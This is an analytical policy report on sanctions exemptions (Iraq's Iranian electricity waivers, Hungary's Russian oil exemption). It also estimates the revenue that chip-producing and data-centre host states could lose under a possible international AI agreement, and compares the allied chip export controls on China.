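The 661 Committee let Jordan buy Iraqi oil without setting an end date, a volume limit or any control over the money. More recent sanctions have had more detailed exemptions. From 2018 to 2025 the United States allowed Iraq to pay for Iranian electricity under short waivers, and restricted how Iran could use the money. In 2022 the European Union banned most Russian oil but exempted pipeline oil, on which Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic depended.

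### Iraq's purchases of Iranian energy

In 2018 President Donald Trump took the United States out of the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme and reimposed American sanctions. Iraq burned Iranian gas in its power stations and bought electricity from Iran. Two days before the oil sanctions took effect that November, Iraqi officials said their country could keep importing Iranian gas, energy supplies and food if it did not pay in dollars, according to The Jerusalem Post's *U.S. grants Iraq waiver over sanctions on Iran*.

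Iraq needed an American waiver, usually for 120 days, to pay for Iranian electricity. In the legal finding for one waiver, reproduced by Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, the Secretary of State determined that the waiver was vital to American national security and certified that "exceptional circumstances" prevented Iraq from significantly reducing its purchases of Iranian petroleum. Gas had a firmer legal basis because, as MEES explains, a 2012 American law already contained an exception that covered it.

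The United States renewed Iraq's electricity waiver for more than six years, sometimes for less than 120 days at a time. When it granted a waiver of only 45 days, the State Department said Iraq had to meet its short-term energy needs while reducing its imports, and called Iran "a highly unreliable source of energy" (Crisis Group).

Iraq paid for the electricity, but Iran could not freely collect the money. The payments went into restricted accounts in Iraq, and Iran could spend them only on humanitarian goods, such as medicine, after Washington approved the release. About $10 billion had built up in these accounts by the time of a later waiver renewal, according to Arab News' *US extends sanctions waiver allowing Iraq to buy electricity from Iran*.

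Iran responded by cutting gas exports to Iraq. This caused unpopular power cuts in the summer heat and pushed Baghdad to ask Washington to release the money. In July 2023 the United States agreed to let Iraq pay into banks outside the country (The National, 2023). Iraq had asked for the change, and the payments then went to a bank in Oman, according to Kurdistan24's *New Procedure for Funding Iraqi Purchase of Iranian Electricity*.

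FDD (2023), an American think tank that favours strict sanctions on Iran, objected that the old arrangement had trapped Iran's money in Iraq and that the new one gave Iran significant relief. The old accounts did hold back a great deal of money, but they also gave Iran a reason to cut off Iraq's gas, which hurt Iraqi households.

### The end of the waiver

On 8 March 2025 the second Trump administration let the waiver expire, as part of a campaign to cut Iran's income and bring it to negotiate over its nuclear programme (USIP's *U.S. Ends Waiver for Iraq to Buy Iran's Electricity*). Iraq's government said it had prepared "for all scenarios", but it hoped to become self-sufficient in energy only by 2028, about three years after the waiver ended (The Jordan Times' *US ends waiver for Iraq to buy Iranian electricity*).

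Estimates of how much power Iraq stood to lose range from 4 to 40 percent, largely because they measure different things. The State Department counted only electricity bought directly from Iran, which made up 4 percent of Iraq's consumption in 2023 (Pamuk, 2025, *Trump administration ends Iraq's waiver to buy Iranian electricity*). S&P Global (2025) put Iraq's reliance on Iran for gas and power together at 22 percent in 2024, while The Jordan Times put it at one third. MEES estimated that Iranian gas and power could provide up to 40 percent of the available power at the summer peak. Gas made up the larger part of Iraq's dependence and did not rely on the waiver that expired.

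Iraq has found some replacement gas. In 2026 two companies began supplying a power station in Kirkuk with 100 million cubic feet a day from the Khor Mor field in Iraqi Kurdistan, under a one-year deal (MEED's *UAE firms begin gas supplies to Iraqi power ministry* (2026)). That can generate roughly 400–600 megawatts, depending on the plant, compared with Iraq's total summer supply of well over 20,000 megawatts.

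*Decades Of Instability, Dependence On Iranian Gas Hollowed Out Iraq's Power Sector* (Tello, 2026) describes backup generators still running that June as temperatures rose above 45°C. The end of the waiver was probably not the main reason. Iraq's energy sector also faced the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the financial, management and security problems listed in The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Energy Challenges Amid the Hormuz Crisis*.

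### Hungary's veto

The European Commission proposed an embargo on Russian oil in early May 2022, about ten weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Any member government could block the plan, because EU sanctions require unanimity. Slovakia, which got almost all its oil imports from Russia, rejected an offer of one extra year and wanted until 2025. The Czech Republic, which got about half of its oil imports from Russia, asked for at least three years (Fortune (2022)).

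Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, compared the EU's proposed oil embargo to an atomic bomb dropped on his country's economy. In *Brussels' oil embargo proposal amounts to an atomic bomb*, a statement on his website, miniszterelnok.hu, he argued that landlocked Hungary could not order oil by tanker as coastal countries could. He said the necessary investments would take five years and the EU had not yet released the funds Hungary could use for them. He also wanted to protect the government's policy of low household energy bills.

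On 16 May Foreign Minister Péter Szijjártó set out Hungary's terms. The EU could either finance a €15–18 billion modernisation of Hungary's energy system or exempt pipeline oil from the embargo (Telex's *Szijjártó on the oil embargo* (2022)).

The full demand was at least 20 times the cost of the work needed to process other oil. Szijjártó put that work at €500–550 million for Hungary's main refinery and €200 million for more pipeline capacity, according to Argus Media. Some of the difference was a real loss, because Szijjártó expected fuel prices to rise by 55–60 percent. But under the UN method described earlier, a claim could include the extra cost of oil but not the cost of modernising a whole energy system.

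The Commission offered up to €2 billion, according to a Reuters story summarised by News.am. Hungary still held out, and its justice minister, Judit Varga, demanded "Solutions first, sanctions afterwards" (Hydrocarbon Processing's *Hungary demands energy investment before backing EU ban on Russian oil* (2022)).

An exemption could be worth more to Hungary than money for the conversion. The refinery could process 161,000 barrels a day. If it ran at full capacity on Russian oil that was $10 a barrel cheaper than the alternative, it would save about $588 million a year. The savings would exceed the cost of converting the refinery and expanding the pipeline in less than two years.

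### What the EU agreed to

EU leaders gave in at a summit on 30–31 May. In their conclusions, they called the exemption "temporary" and promised to return to it "as soon as possible" (European Council, 2022). The Belgian prime minister, Alexander De Croo, said it was "absolutely not indefinite". Germany and Poland also received Russian oil by pipeline, but promised to stop buying it despite the exemption (Argus Media).

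The legal text, Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/879* (2022), contained no end date. Its main terms were:

- Pipeline oil is exempt until the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, decides otherwise.
- Recipients may not resell the oil to other countries. From February 2023 the ban also covered fuels made from it, with a ten-month extension for sales to the Czech Republic.
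- Governments report every three months on how much oil arrives through each pipeline.
- If the pipeline stops for reasons outside a landlocked state's control, that state may import Russian oil by sea.

The preamble tells the exempted states to take "all necessary measures" to find other supplies, but the articles set no deadline for this. The same regulation did set deadlines for other exemptions, allowing Bulgaria to authorise imports of Russian oil by sea until the end of 2024 and Croatia to authorise imports of a particular refinery feedstock until the end of 2023. Hungary and Slovakia, by contrast, could veto a Council decision to end the pipeline exemption.

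The resale ban was partly meant to limit unfair competition, since refineries with access to Russian oil could have lower costs than their rivals. Leaders had promised a level playing field, but Euronews (2022) described the pledge as vague.

### What happened to the three buyers

The Czech Republic found other supplies and now gets its oil by pipeline through Italy and Germany. *Словакия добилась продления исключения из санкций США на закупку нефти из РФ* (Калинина, 2026) reports that Slovakia and Hungary were the EU's last buyers of Russian oil by November 2026. According to DW, both countries had increased their supplies of Russian oil and gas since the invasion. Slovakia had asked for time until 2025 but received an open-ended exemption.

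American sanctions on the Russian oil company Lukoil then created a second obstacle. In November 2025 Orbán obtained an exemption from Washington (S&P Global). It was due to expire on 21 November 2026, according to *Meghosszabbította Szlovákia mentességét az oroszolaj-szankciók alól az Egyesült Államok* (Molnár, 2026).

On 27 January 2026, oil stopped flowing to Hungary and Slovakia through Druzhba, a pipeline that crosses Ukraine. The two governments said Ukraine could restart the pipeline but would not. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, denied a deliberate blockade and blamed a Russian attack, according to The European Conservative. Hungary suspended diesel shipments to Ukraine and threatened to block a $106 billion EU loan to Ukraine until the oil returned (Fortune (2026)). The 2022 exemption had resolved an earlier Hungarian veto, but it also preserved the oil supply that Hungary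 was now threatening a second veto to protect.

The stoppage also tested Hungary's claim that it had no alternative. Hungary and Slovakia reported in the Council of the EU's *Security of oil supply implications of the disruption* (2026) that each had released 250,000 tons of crude from its reserves, enough to run Hungary's main refinery for about eleven days. The Hungarian oil company MOL ordered crude from Saudi Arabia, Norway, Kazakhstan and Libya. The first ships reached Croatia in early March, and the governments expected regular supplies by the end of the month if the Adria pipeline from the Croatian coast could carry enough.

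They had also asked the Commission to ensure that Croatia delivered Russian oil that MOL had ordered by sea. This request weakened Orbán's original argument, because a pipeline that can carry Russian oil from the coast can also carry non-Russian oil. The remaining obstacles were price, capacity and refinery design. The two governments expected other types of crude to yield less diesel for a time, and were still discussing how to test whether the Adria pipeline could supply both countries continuously.

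In March the EU offered technical and financial help to repair the Druzhba pipeline and restore imports of Russian oil, even though it wanted its members to give up those imports. It also promised to keep working on routes for non-Russian oil.

### The position in December 2026

Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, replaced Viktor Orbán's government in May 2026. The new foreign minister, Anita Orbán, said Hungary wanted to stop buying Russian oil and that MOL was adapting its refining capacity (The Insider's *Hungary to give up Russian gas by fall 2027* (2026)). But in October Magyar said Hungary could not stop soon (Kommersant's *Мадьяр* (2026)), and he asked Washington to extend the exemption by at least a year (Vedomosti's *Мадьяр призвал США продлить исключение Венгрии из санкций на покупку нефти* (2026)).

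The United States extended its guidance on Hungary's Russian oil imports by four months, until 19 March 2027. The guidance covers purchases through the Druzhba pipeline that involve Lukoil. Washington also extended guidance on payments for Russian gas. Economy Minister István Kapitány said this gave Hungary time to prepare its winter supplies, according to Budapest Business Journal's *U.S. Extends Guidance on Hungary's Russian Oil Imports Until March 2027* (2026). Slovakia received an extension of 120 days, until 21 March.

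The Commission had promised to propose a separate law banning Russian oil by the end of 2027 (European Parliament's *Phasing-out imports of Russian gas in the EU*). It planned to publish the proposal on 15 April 2026, three days after Hungary's election, to keep the ban from becoming a major campaign issue (Arab News' *EU to propose permanent ban on Russian oil after Hungary election* (2026)). In March it dropped that date (Arab News' *EU delays April 15 proposal to permanently ban Russian oil imports* (2026)).

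### Whether the exemptions reduced dependence

The American and European permits differed most in how long they lasted and who controlled the money.

| | US waiver for Iraqi electricity | EU pipeline exemption | US exemption for Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Usually 120 days, renewable | None | About a year, then four months |
| Control of the money | Restricted accounts, with limited releases for humanitarian goods | None | None announced |
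| Duty to find other supplies | Encouraged, with no fixed deadline | In the preamble, with no deadline | None announced |
| Reporting | Secretary of State notified Congress of renewals | Volumes reported to the Commission every three months | None announced |

The EU's reports could show whether a country was buying less Russian oil, but not how much money Russia received. A poor report had no automatic consequence. A separate EU law later required countries still importing Russian oil to submit plans by March 2026 for finding other supplies.

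Iraq reduced its dependence on Iranian energy. The State Department said Iraq had cut these imports by more than half since 2020 and doubled its own electricity generation over a decade. The department was defending the waivers at the time, so it had an interest in reporting progress. Even if the figures are right, the waiver renewals may not have caused the change, since Iran's repeated gas cuts also gave Iraq a strong reason to find other supplies.

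The EU exemption let countries keep depending on Russian oil, but the Czech Republic, which had the same exemption as Hungary and Slovakia, stopped buying it. The Czech Republic was less dependent to begin with, and its government wanted to end that dependence. Orbán's government in Hungary doubted that the embargo would help and benefited from cheap Russian oil, so with no deadline on the exemption, it had little reason to change.

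Hungary's plans for gas suggest that a deadline matters. The EU banned Russian pipeline gas from autumn 2027 through ordinary legislation, which no single government can veto. Orbán's government challenged the law in court, but the government that replaced it is preparing to comply by November 2027. In an interview on 3 December 2026, Kapitány would not give a similar date for oil (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Hungary plans to end Russian gas imports by November 2027*, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because Hungary has more alternative routes for gas than for oil.

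The Hungarian oil company MOL says it could stop importing Russian oil by the end of 2027. It wants EU money to expand other pipeline routes, and its chief executive warns that higher energy costs could cause political instability in Hungary and Slovakia (Euronews' *Hungary's MOL seeks EU funding as CEO warns of costs* (2026)). In 2022, Hungary also asked for money for pipeline capacity, but the EU granted the exemption without tying it to a deadline for that work.

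## Which states would lose revenue under an AI agreement

No international agreement limits the training of AI models or the production of AI chips, the specialised processors that run these models. Proposals for one are still "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage", according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). How much an AI agreement would cost any state therefore depends on which limits governments choose.

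Pressure to limit AI development grew in 2026. In July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called for an international framework that could deliberately slow development (Hsiao 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms*). In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, proposed "pacing" development in three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, then common limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that it can be verified. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao 2026) adds that Amodei accepts that a verifiable limit with China may not be achievable.

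Seventeen senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal AI agreement with China, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. So far the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the hotline, outlines a US law on pacing and again opposes a pause.

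Pacing of this kind would probably cost chip-producing states little, because companies would keep training models and buying chips. But limits on AI development could later spread to chips. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause during which the world's computing power keeps growing. The more computing power a cheating country has, the sooner it can secretly catch up with the most advanced models, and the less time others have to respond. In one example, the agreement can hold for about 19 months. A cap on chip output would slow the growth in computing power.

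### What the 2025 draft would do to the chip trade

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty with much stricter terms. It would stop progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the coalition and could each veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

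Its main provisions on the chip trade are:

- Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory to the data center, including the high-bandwidth memory inside them. Any plant that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
- The United States and China could together cap the world's yearly output of AI chips, leaving enough to replace old chips and expand modestly for approved uses.
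- Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, but would normally have to refuse sales to non-members.
- Sales of chipmaking machines would need the agreement of both leading powers, even when buyer and seller were members.

The draft also bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is a low limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need two years to reach it, so a data center with 100,000 of them could reach it in about three hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, used three times as many calculations.

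Anyone who owns more than 16 such chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in declared and monitored data centers. Large data centers could stay where they are, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models. But inspectors could order a data center to switch off chips whose use they could not verify, and could ask a country to concentrate its chips in fewer places. *The Closing Window* (2026) bases its plan on this draft, and keeps the tracking of chip production and the rule that only monitored data centers receive new chips.

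### How each limit reaches a state's income

| Limit | Chip prices | Chips sold | Who loses most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip output | Rise | Fall | Makers of chipmaking machines |
| Ban on sales to non-members | Fall among members | Fall, unless members buy more | Producers with customers outside, and hosts outside |
| Cap on training computation | Fall | Fall | Chip producers and the home states of AI developers |
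| Limit on new data centers | Fall | Fall | Hosts, builders and chip producers |

An output cap makes chips scarce, so producers sell fewer of them at a higher price, and their revenue can rise or fall. The other three limits reduce the number of buyers.

The loss from a sales ban depends on whether members want the chips that outsiders can no longer buy. In late 2026, many buyers could not get enough memory chips, so producers could have redirected some sales without cutting prices. When supply matches demand, producers would have to offer members a discount or leave machines idle.

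A ban would also reduce the income of states that host data centers but stay outside the agreement, because they could not buy new chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could go further and stop renting computing power to them. A host's cost of joining is therefore the difference between what it would earn outside the agreement, possibly with no new chips, and what it would earn as a member.

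A training cap would leave AI companies with more chips than they need. They could use some of the extra chips to run existing models for customers, which the draft allows. The drop in chip sales would depend on how quickly that use grew and whether customers still wanted as much computing power once new models stopped improving.

When new data centers are limited, the host state loses construction work and later income from electricity and tax, and the state that produces the chips loses orders. The 2025 draft sets no numerical limit on data centers, but a cap on chips would have a similar effect, because a data center has little use without them.

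### When an output cap pays producers

The effect of an output cap on revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 1 percent price rise reduces purchases by half a percent, so a cap that cuts chip sales by 10 percent raises the price by about 20 percent. With an elasticity of −2, the same cap raises the price by about 5 percent.

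If c is the share of output that the cap removes and e is the elasticity without its minus sign, then roughly

new revenue ÷ old revenue = (1 − c) × (1 + c/e)

For a cut of 10 percent, this gives:

| Elasticity | Change in price | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +50% | +35% |
| −0.5 | +20% | +8% |
| −0.7 | +14% | +3% |
| −1 | +10% | −1% |
| −2 | +5% | −5.5% |

Producers also save the cost of the chips they no longer make, so their profits can rise even if their revenue falls slightly.

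The formula treats demand as a straight line, and this simplification matters more for deeper cuts. At an elasticity of −0.5, cutting output by a quarter raises revenue by 12.5 percent, cutting it by half leaves revenue unchanged, and cutting it by 60 percent lowers revenue by 12 percent. A cap that only let buyers replace old chips could cut output this deeply, compared with what a fast-growing market would otherwise buy.

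Estimates of the price elasticity of demand differ widely. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes values between −0.2 and −0.7 for AI computing, because computing costs are small compared with the value of the services. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) predicts that independent developers will react strongly to prices, while industrial users such as makers of self-driving cars will hardly react. Total demand would then become less elastic as industrial use grows.

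*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reaches the opposite result. It argues that cheaper AI leads companies to adopt more complex AI agents, which use far more computing power, so total spending can rise as prices fall. This requires a price elasticity of demand below −1, a rule that *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) states for computing markets in general. If demand is that elastic, a cap that pushes prices up would reduce total spending.

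None of these values measures demand for chips, which is probably less elastic than demand for computing. If chips make up half the cost of a computing service, a 10 percent rise in chip prices makes the service only 5 percent more expensive. But demand for chips could become more elastic if a cap lasted for years, because customers would have time to find ways to use fewer of them. A small cap would therefore be more likely to raise producers' revenue at first than after several years.

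The extra revenue might also go to a country other than the one that makes the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them. If Nvidia raised its prices but kept paying TSMC the same amount per chip, the United States would gain from the cap and Taiwan would lose.

A limit on use has no such upside for producers. Suppose a training cap removes a fifth of the demand for chips at every price. If the price elasticity of demand is −0.5, and producers cut output by 1.5 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, the price falls by 10 percent and the number sold by 15 percent. Revenue falls by 23.5 percent. If producers kept output unchanged, the price would have to fall by 40 percent for buyers to take all the chips.

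### The states that make chips

South Korea and Taiwan are the most clearly exposed because AI already accounts for much of their export growth. Exports from South Korea, which makes memory chips, doubled in a year to $121.6 billion in November 2026 (Xinhua, *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom*, 2026). Exports from Taiwan, which makes processors and assembles servers, rose from $78.5 billion in May (Hsu, *AI drives exports to near record high*, 2026) to $96.8 billion in October. Taiwan's finance ministry attributed the August record to AI and cloud demand and higher electronics prices (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan's August exports hit record high on AI-related demand*, 2026).

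The October figures for Taiwan come from EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026), and the chip share for South Korea comes from 박's *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (2026).

| | South Korea, November 2026 | Taiwan, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exports | $121.6 billion | $96.8 billion |
| Growth in a year | 100% | 59% |
| Most exposed goods | Chips, $63.0 billion (52%) | Two technology categories, about $80 billion (83%) |
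| Imports | $73.0 billion | $68.9 billion |
| Trade surplus | $48.6 billion | $27.9 billion |

Taiwan depends more on technology exports than South Korea does, but it probably keeps less of each dollar earned from them, because its server makers import many of their parts. Taiwan's imports grew by 75 percent in the year to October, faster than its exports. Even if every import had gone into technology goods, Taiwan would have kept at least $11 billion of the $80 billion. The true figure is higher because Taiwan also imported food, household fuel and new machinery. A Korean memory chip inside a Taiwanese server appears in both countries' exports, so adding their gross losses would count it twice.

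South Korea would also be vulnerable to a sales ban. In November, its exports to China were $30.6 billion, a quarter of the total, and its exports to the United States were $26.2 billion, according to The Korea Times (2026). China and the United States would both be members under the 2025 draft, so South Korea could keep both markets. If an agreement among American allies excluded China, South Korea could lose much of its chip trade there.

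China might also join only after a period of pressure. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, 2026) argues that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to obtain a mutual deal. If Washington carried out the threat and asked South Korea to take part, South Korea would lose sales to China, its largest customer, before any AI agreement existed. It would then be a frontline state in the ordinary sense.

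Taiwan might also be unable to sign a treaty, because it does not belong to the UN and China claims it as its own territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan would then have to accept a cap on its largest industry without a vote on how strict the cap was.

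The Netherlands and Japan could lose a larger share of their sales to the chip industry than chipmakers would lose of their own sales. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan is a major supplier of other chipmaking equipment and materials. Chip plants buy most new machines to expand. If they expand capacity by 20 percent a year and replace another 5 percent, a cap that stopped expansion would leave only the replacements, cutting machine sales by 80 percent while chip output stayed the same. Higher chip prices would not raise machine sales, because no plant could use an extra machine. Suppliers of chemicals and spare parts would lose much less, because existing plants would still need their products.

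The United States is exposed in more ways than any other state. It has the main chip designer, the largest cloud companies, most of the leading AI developers and many of their data centers. An output cap could raise Nvidia's revenue, but a training cap would hurt all of these companies. China also has leading AI developers, and an output cap might freeze its growing chip industry while it is still behind. But the 2025 draft would give both countries a veto, so either could refuse a cap or shape it to protect its own companies. South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands would not have that power unless the two leading countries invited them onto the council.

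### An estimate for South Korea

Suppose an agreement caps training and stops the construction of new AI data centers. South Korea exports $720 billion of chips a year, or $60 billion a month, which is slightly less than it exported in November 2026. Assume that AI data centers buy $400 billion of these chips a year, and that the agreement reduces the number they buy by 25 percent and the price by 20 percent.

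We can apply the UN method described earlier by assuming that imported materials and parts cost 20 percent of AI chip sales before the agreement, and that half of the idle capacity switches to memory for phones and personal computers, which sells for half as much.

| | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| AI chip sales before the agreement | 400 |
| AI chip sales afterwards | 240 |
| Gross loss | 160 |
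| Imported inputs saved | −20 |
| Income from other memory, after its inputs | −15 |
| Net loss | 125 |

The deductions are small because half of the gross loss, $80 billion, comes from the lower price. A factory that sells the same chip for less still buys the same materials. By contrast, most of what Iraq's neighbours lost in border trade came from goods they stopped selling.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

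| Change | Result ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| The price of AI chips falls by 40 percent | Loss of 185 |
| Other chips also become 10 percent cheaper | Loss of 157 |
| All the idle capacity finds other work | Loss of 110 |
| AI data centers buy only $300 billion of chips | Loss of 94 |
| A 10 percent output cap replaces the limits on use, elasticity −2 | Loss of 8 |
| A 10 percent output cap replaces the limits on use, elasticity −0.5 | Gain of 46 |

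The price of other chips would quite likely fall if AI companies bought less, because factories would then make more ordinary memory. 박 explains that memory makers have expanded production for AI, which leaves less capacity for ordinary memory and raises its price. The contract price of one standard memory chip rose from $45 in July 2026 to $51 in November.

The choice of a normal year matters even more. Korean chip exports were only about $17 billion in November 2025, or $207 billion a year at that rate. In the first scenario, South Korea would still export $585 billion of chips after the agreement, nearly three times as much. A donor could argue that South Korea had lost only the windfall from a shortage, as the Coalition for International Justice argued about Turkey's wartime trade with Iraq. South Korea could reply that its companies had built factories expecting the demand to last. Memory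 prices have often risen and fallen sharply, so projecting late-2026 prices forward for ten years would probably overstate the loss.

If the whole $125 billion loss came out of company profits and the tax rate were 25 percent, the government would lose about $31 billion a year in tax. Shareholders, some of them foreign, would bear the rest. One year's tax loss would be almost three times what donors had paid Egypt, Jordan, Turkey and other countries by October 1991, without adjusting for inflation.

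### The states that host data centers

A recent American rule shows how limits on chip sales affect countries that host data centers. On 19 November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies also need a licence to supply data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule restored earlier licence requirements for other groups of countries, including one that has long included the United Arab Emirates. According to BIS (2026), the American agency that administers export controls, the rule aims to stop customers from using data centers in third countries to get around chip export limits.

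Malaysia can still attract American cloud companies, but local operators and operators with Chinese customers may have to wait for a licence or cancel their plans. An AI agreement with a sales ban could similarly reduce host countries' income from some operators but not others.

The United Arab Emirates could lose rent and electricity sales, and its state funds also invest in AI companies and infrastructure. A training cap could lower the value of those investments even if every data center in the country stayed open. Ireland's largest risk is to its tax revenue. It collects much of its corporation tax from a few American multinationals, and the amount depends more on where they report their profits than on how many servers they keep in Ireland.

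Governments designing an agreement may also prefer that fewer countries host data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out that concentrating computing power reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. This would make inspections easier, but small hosts would lose their data centers to larger hosts.

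### An estimate for a host

The investment a host government announces is usually much larger than the income its people would receive. Suppose a host expected companies to spend $40 billion over two years building data centers that would use one gigawatt of electricity, but an AI agreement stopped the project before work began.

Chips and servers, all imported, would have cost $28 billion. Of the remaining $12 billion for buildings, power and cooling, $5 billion would have been spent on imported machinery. That leaves $7 billion of local construction work over two years, or $3.5 billion a year. If half of the builders and their suppliers find other work, the net loss is $1.75 billion a year.

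Once the data centers opened, the income would have been smaller but lasted longer. Running at 80 percent of full power, they would have used about 7 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, which would have cost them about $560 million at $80 per megawatt-hour.

| Lasting income | Gross ($ million a year) | Net loss ($ million a year) | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 560 | 280 | Power stations burn less fuel |
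| Wages and local services | 140 | 70 | Half of the workers and firms find other customers |
| Tax and rent | 150 | 150 | |
| Total | 850 | 500 | |

Over ten years the host loses $3.5 billion from construction and $4 billion from the eight years of operation that would have followed. The total of $7.5 billion is less than a fifth of the announced investment.

Two local conditions could greatly change the host's yearly loss of $500 million. If the host had promised the companies a tax holiday worth $100 million a year, it would lose only $400 million. If the host was short of electricity and could sell all the power meant for the project to other customers at the same price, it would lose $220 million. A government that had already built power stations for the project might find no other buyers for the electricity, and would still have to repay the construction loans.

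States would lose no construction income from data centers that are already open. Under the 2025 draft, these centers could keep running existing models, so their host states would keep most of the electricity, wage and tax income until the chips wore out. After that, their income would depend on the output cap and on which countries received the replacement chips.

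## What chip-producing states received for joining export controls

Controls on selling advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China are the nearest real test of whether producers will give up revenue. The United States imposed its main controls in October 2022 and pressed the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to join. All three trade heavily with China, so they are frontline states in the same sense as Iraq's neighbours. Washington has announced no payment to any of them.

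### Aid and threats in the Cold War

The United States and its allies had done something similar against the Soviet bloc. In 1949 they began coordinating their export controls through a committee called CoCom (Heritage Foundation, *Staunching the Technology Flow to Moscow*). Many members depended on American aid. President Truman put postwar aid to Western Europe at $25.8 billion in a letter published by the Truman Library (1952). The aid was for recovery and defence, but Congress tied it to export controls. A June 1951 law required recipients to certify every month that they had shipped no forbidden goods (Truman Library, 1951). The Battle Act replaced it that October (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*). It required the United States to end all aid to any country that knowingly let arms through to the bloc. The president could continue aid to a country that did the same with oil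 or other strategic goods if stopping it would clearly harm American security.

Truman used this exception for the Netherlands, Denmark, Italy, Britain and France, which had let through $5.8 million of drilling equipment, machine tools and other goods under contracts signed before the embargo lists were drawn up. He argued that cutting off aid would endanger a $25 billion investment in Western defence over a few million dollars of exports. He also argued that it would push Europe back towards trade with the East, because American aid had helped it manage with fewer Eastern supplies. The threat still had some effect, as the Europeans cancelled about a quarter of the outstanding contracts after Washington asked for a freeze on such shipments.

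### What the Netherlands and Japan restricted

ASML's two main kinds of lithography machine are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, and older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser ones. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, and in 2023 the Dutch government also limited exports of some DUV machines, as Stanciuc reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). In July 2023 Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both governments presented the limits as security measures and did not name China.

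The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding in January 2023 but never published its terms, so there may have been private concessions. The visible benefit to the Netherlands and Japan was an exemption that let them decide for themselves which licences to grant. The United States claims authority over many foreign machines that contain American parts or technology, but its rules exempt some exports from allied countries.

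They used that freedom to impose looser controls than the United States did. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, argues that the gap let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines. Chipmakers could use these machines to make advanced chips by printing the same layer in several passes, a technique called multi-patterning. The controls were fully effective for EUV machines, which only ASML makes, but much less effective for the older DUV machines.

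### Sales rose before they fell

ASML's sales to China grew rapidly as governments tightened the controls. China bought about 14 percent of ASML's machines by value in 2022, the last full year before the Dutch limits. Tom's Hardware puts China's share at 41 percent in 2024, and TrendForce puts it at 33 percent in 2025. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expected a share of about 20 percent in 2026.

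| | China's share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% of machine sales | €2.2 billion |
| 2024 | 41% of machine sales | €8.9 billion |
| 2025 | 33% of machine sales | €8.1 billion |
| 2026 (expected) | 20% of all sales | €7.8 billion |

The value for 2026 assumes total sales of €39 billion, the top of the range ASML forecast in January in *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report. Unlike the earlier figures, the 2026 value includes servicing, so the decline since 2025 is somewhat larger than the table shows.

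Chinese firms had good reason to buy early, before the rules became stricter, but stockpiling only partly explains China's share of ASML's sales. ASML was also working through a backlog of Chinese orders, and demand for its older machines was weak elsewhere. In July 2025 it still expected China to provide only about 25 percent of that year's revenue, according to Caixin (2026).

China's share of sales also rose at Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, from about a quarter in the year before the Japanese controls to almost half in the spring of 2024.

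Estimates of ASML's loss depend heavily on the comparison year. Its annual sales to China are more than €1 billion below their 2024 level but over €5 billion above their 2022 level. Neither year is a reliable guide to what China would have bought without controls, because early orders inflated sales in 2024 and China's chip industry has expanded since 2022.

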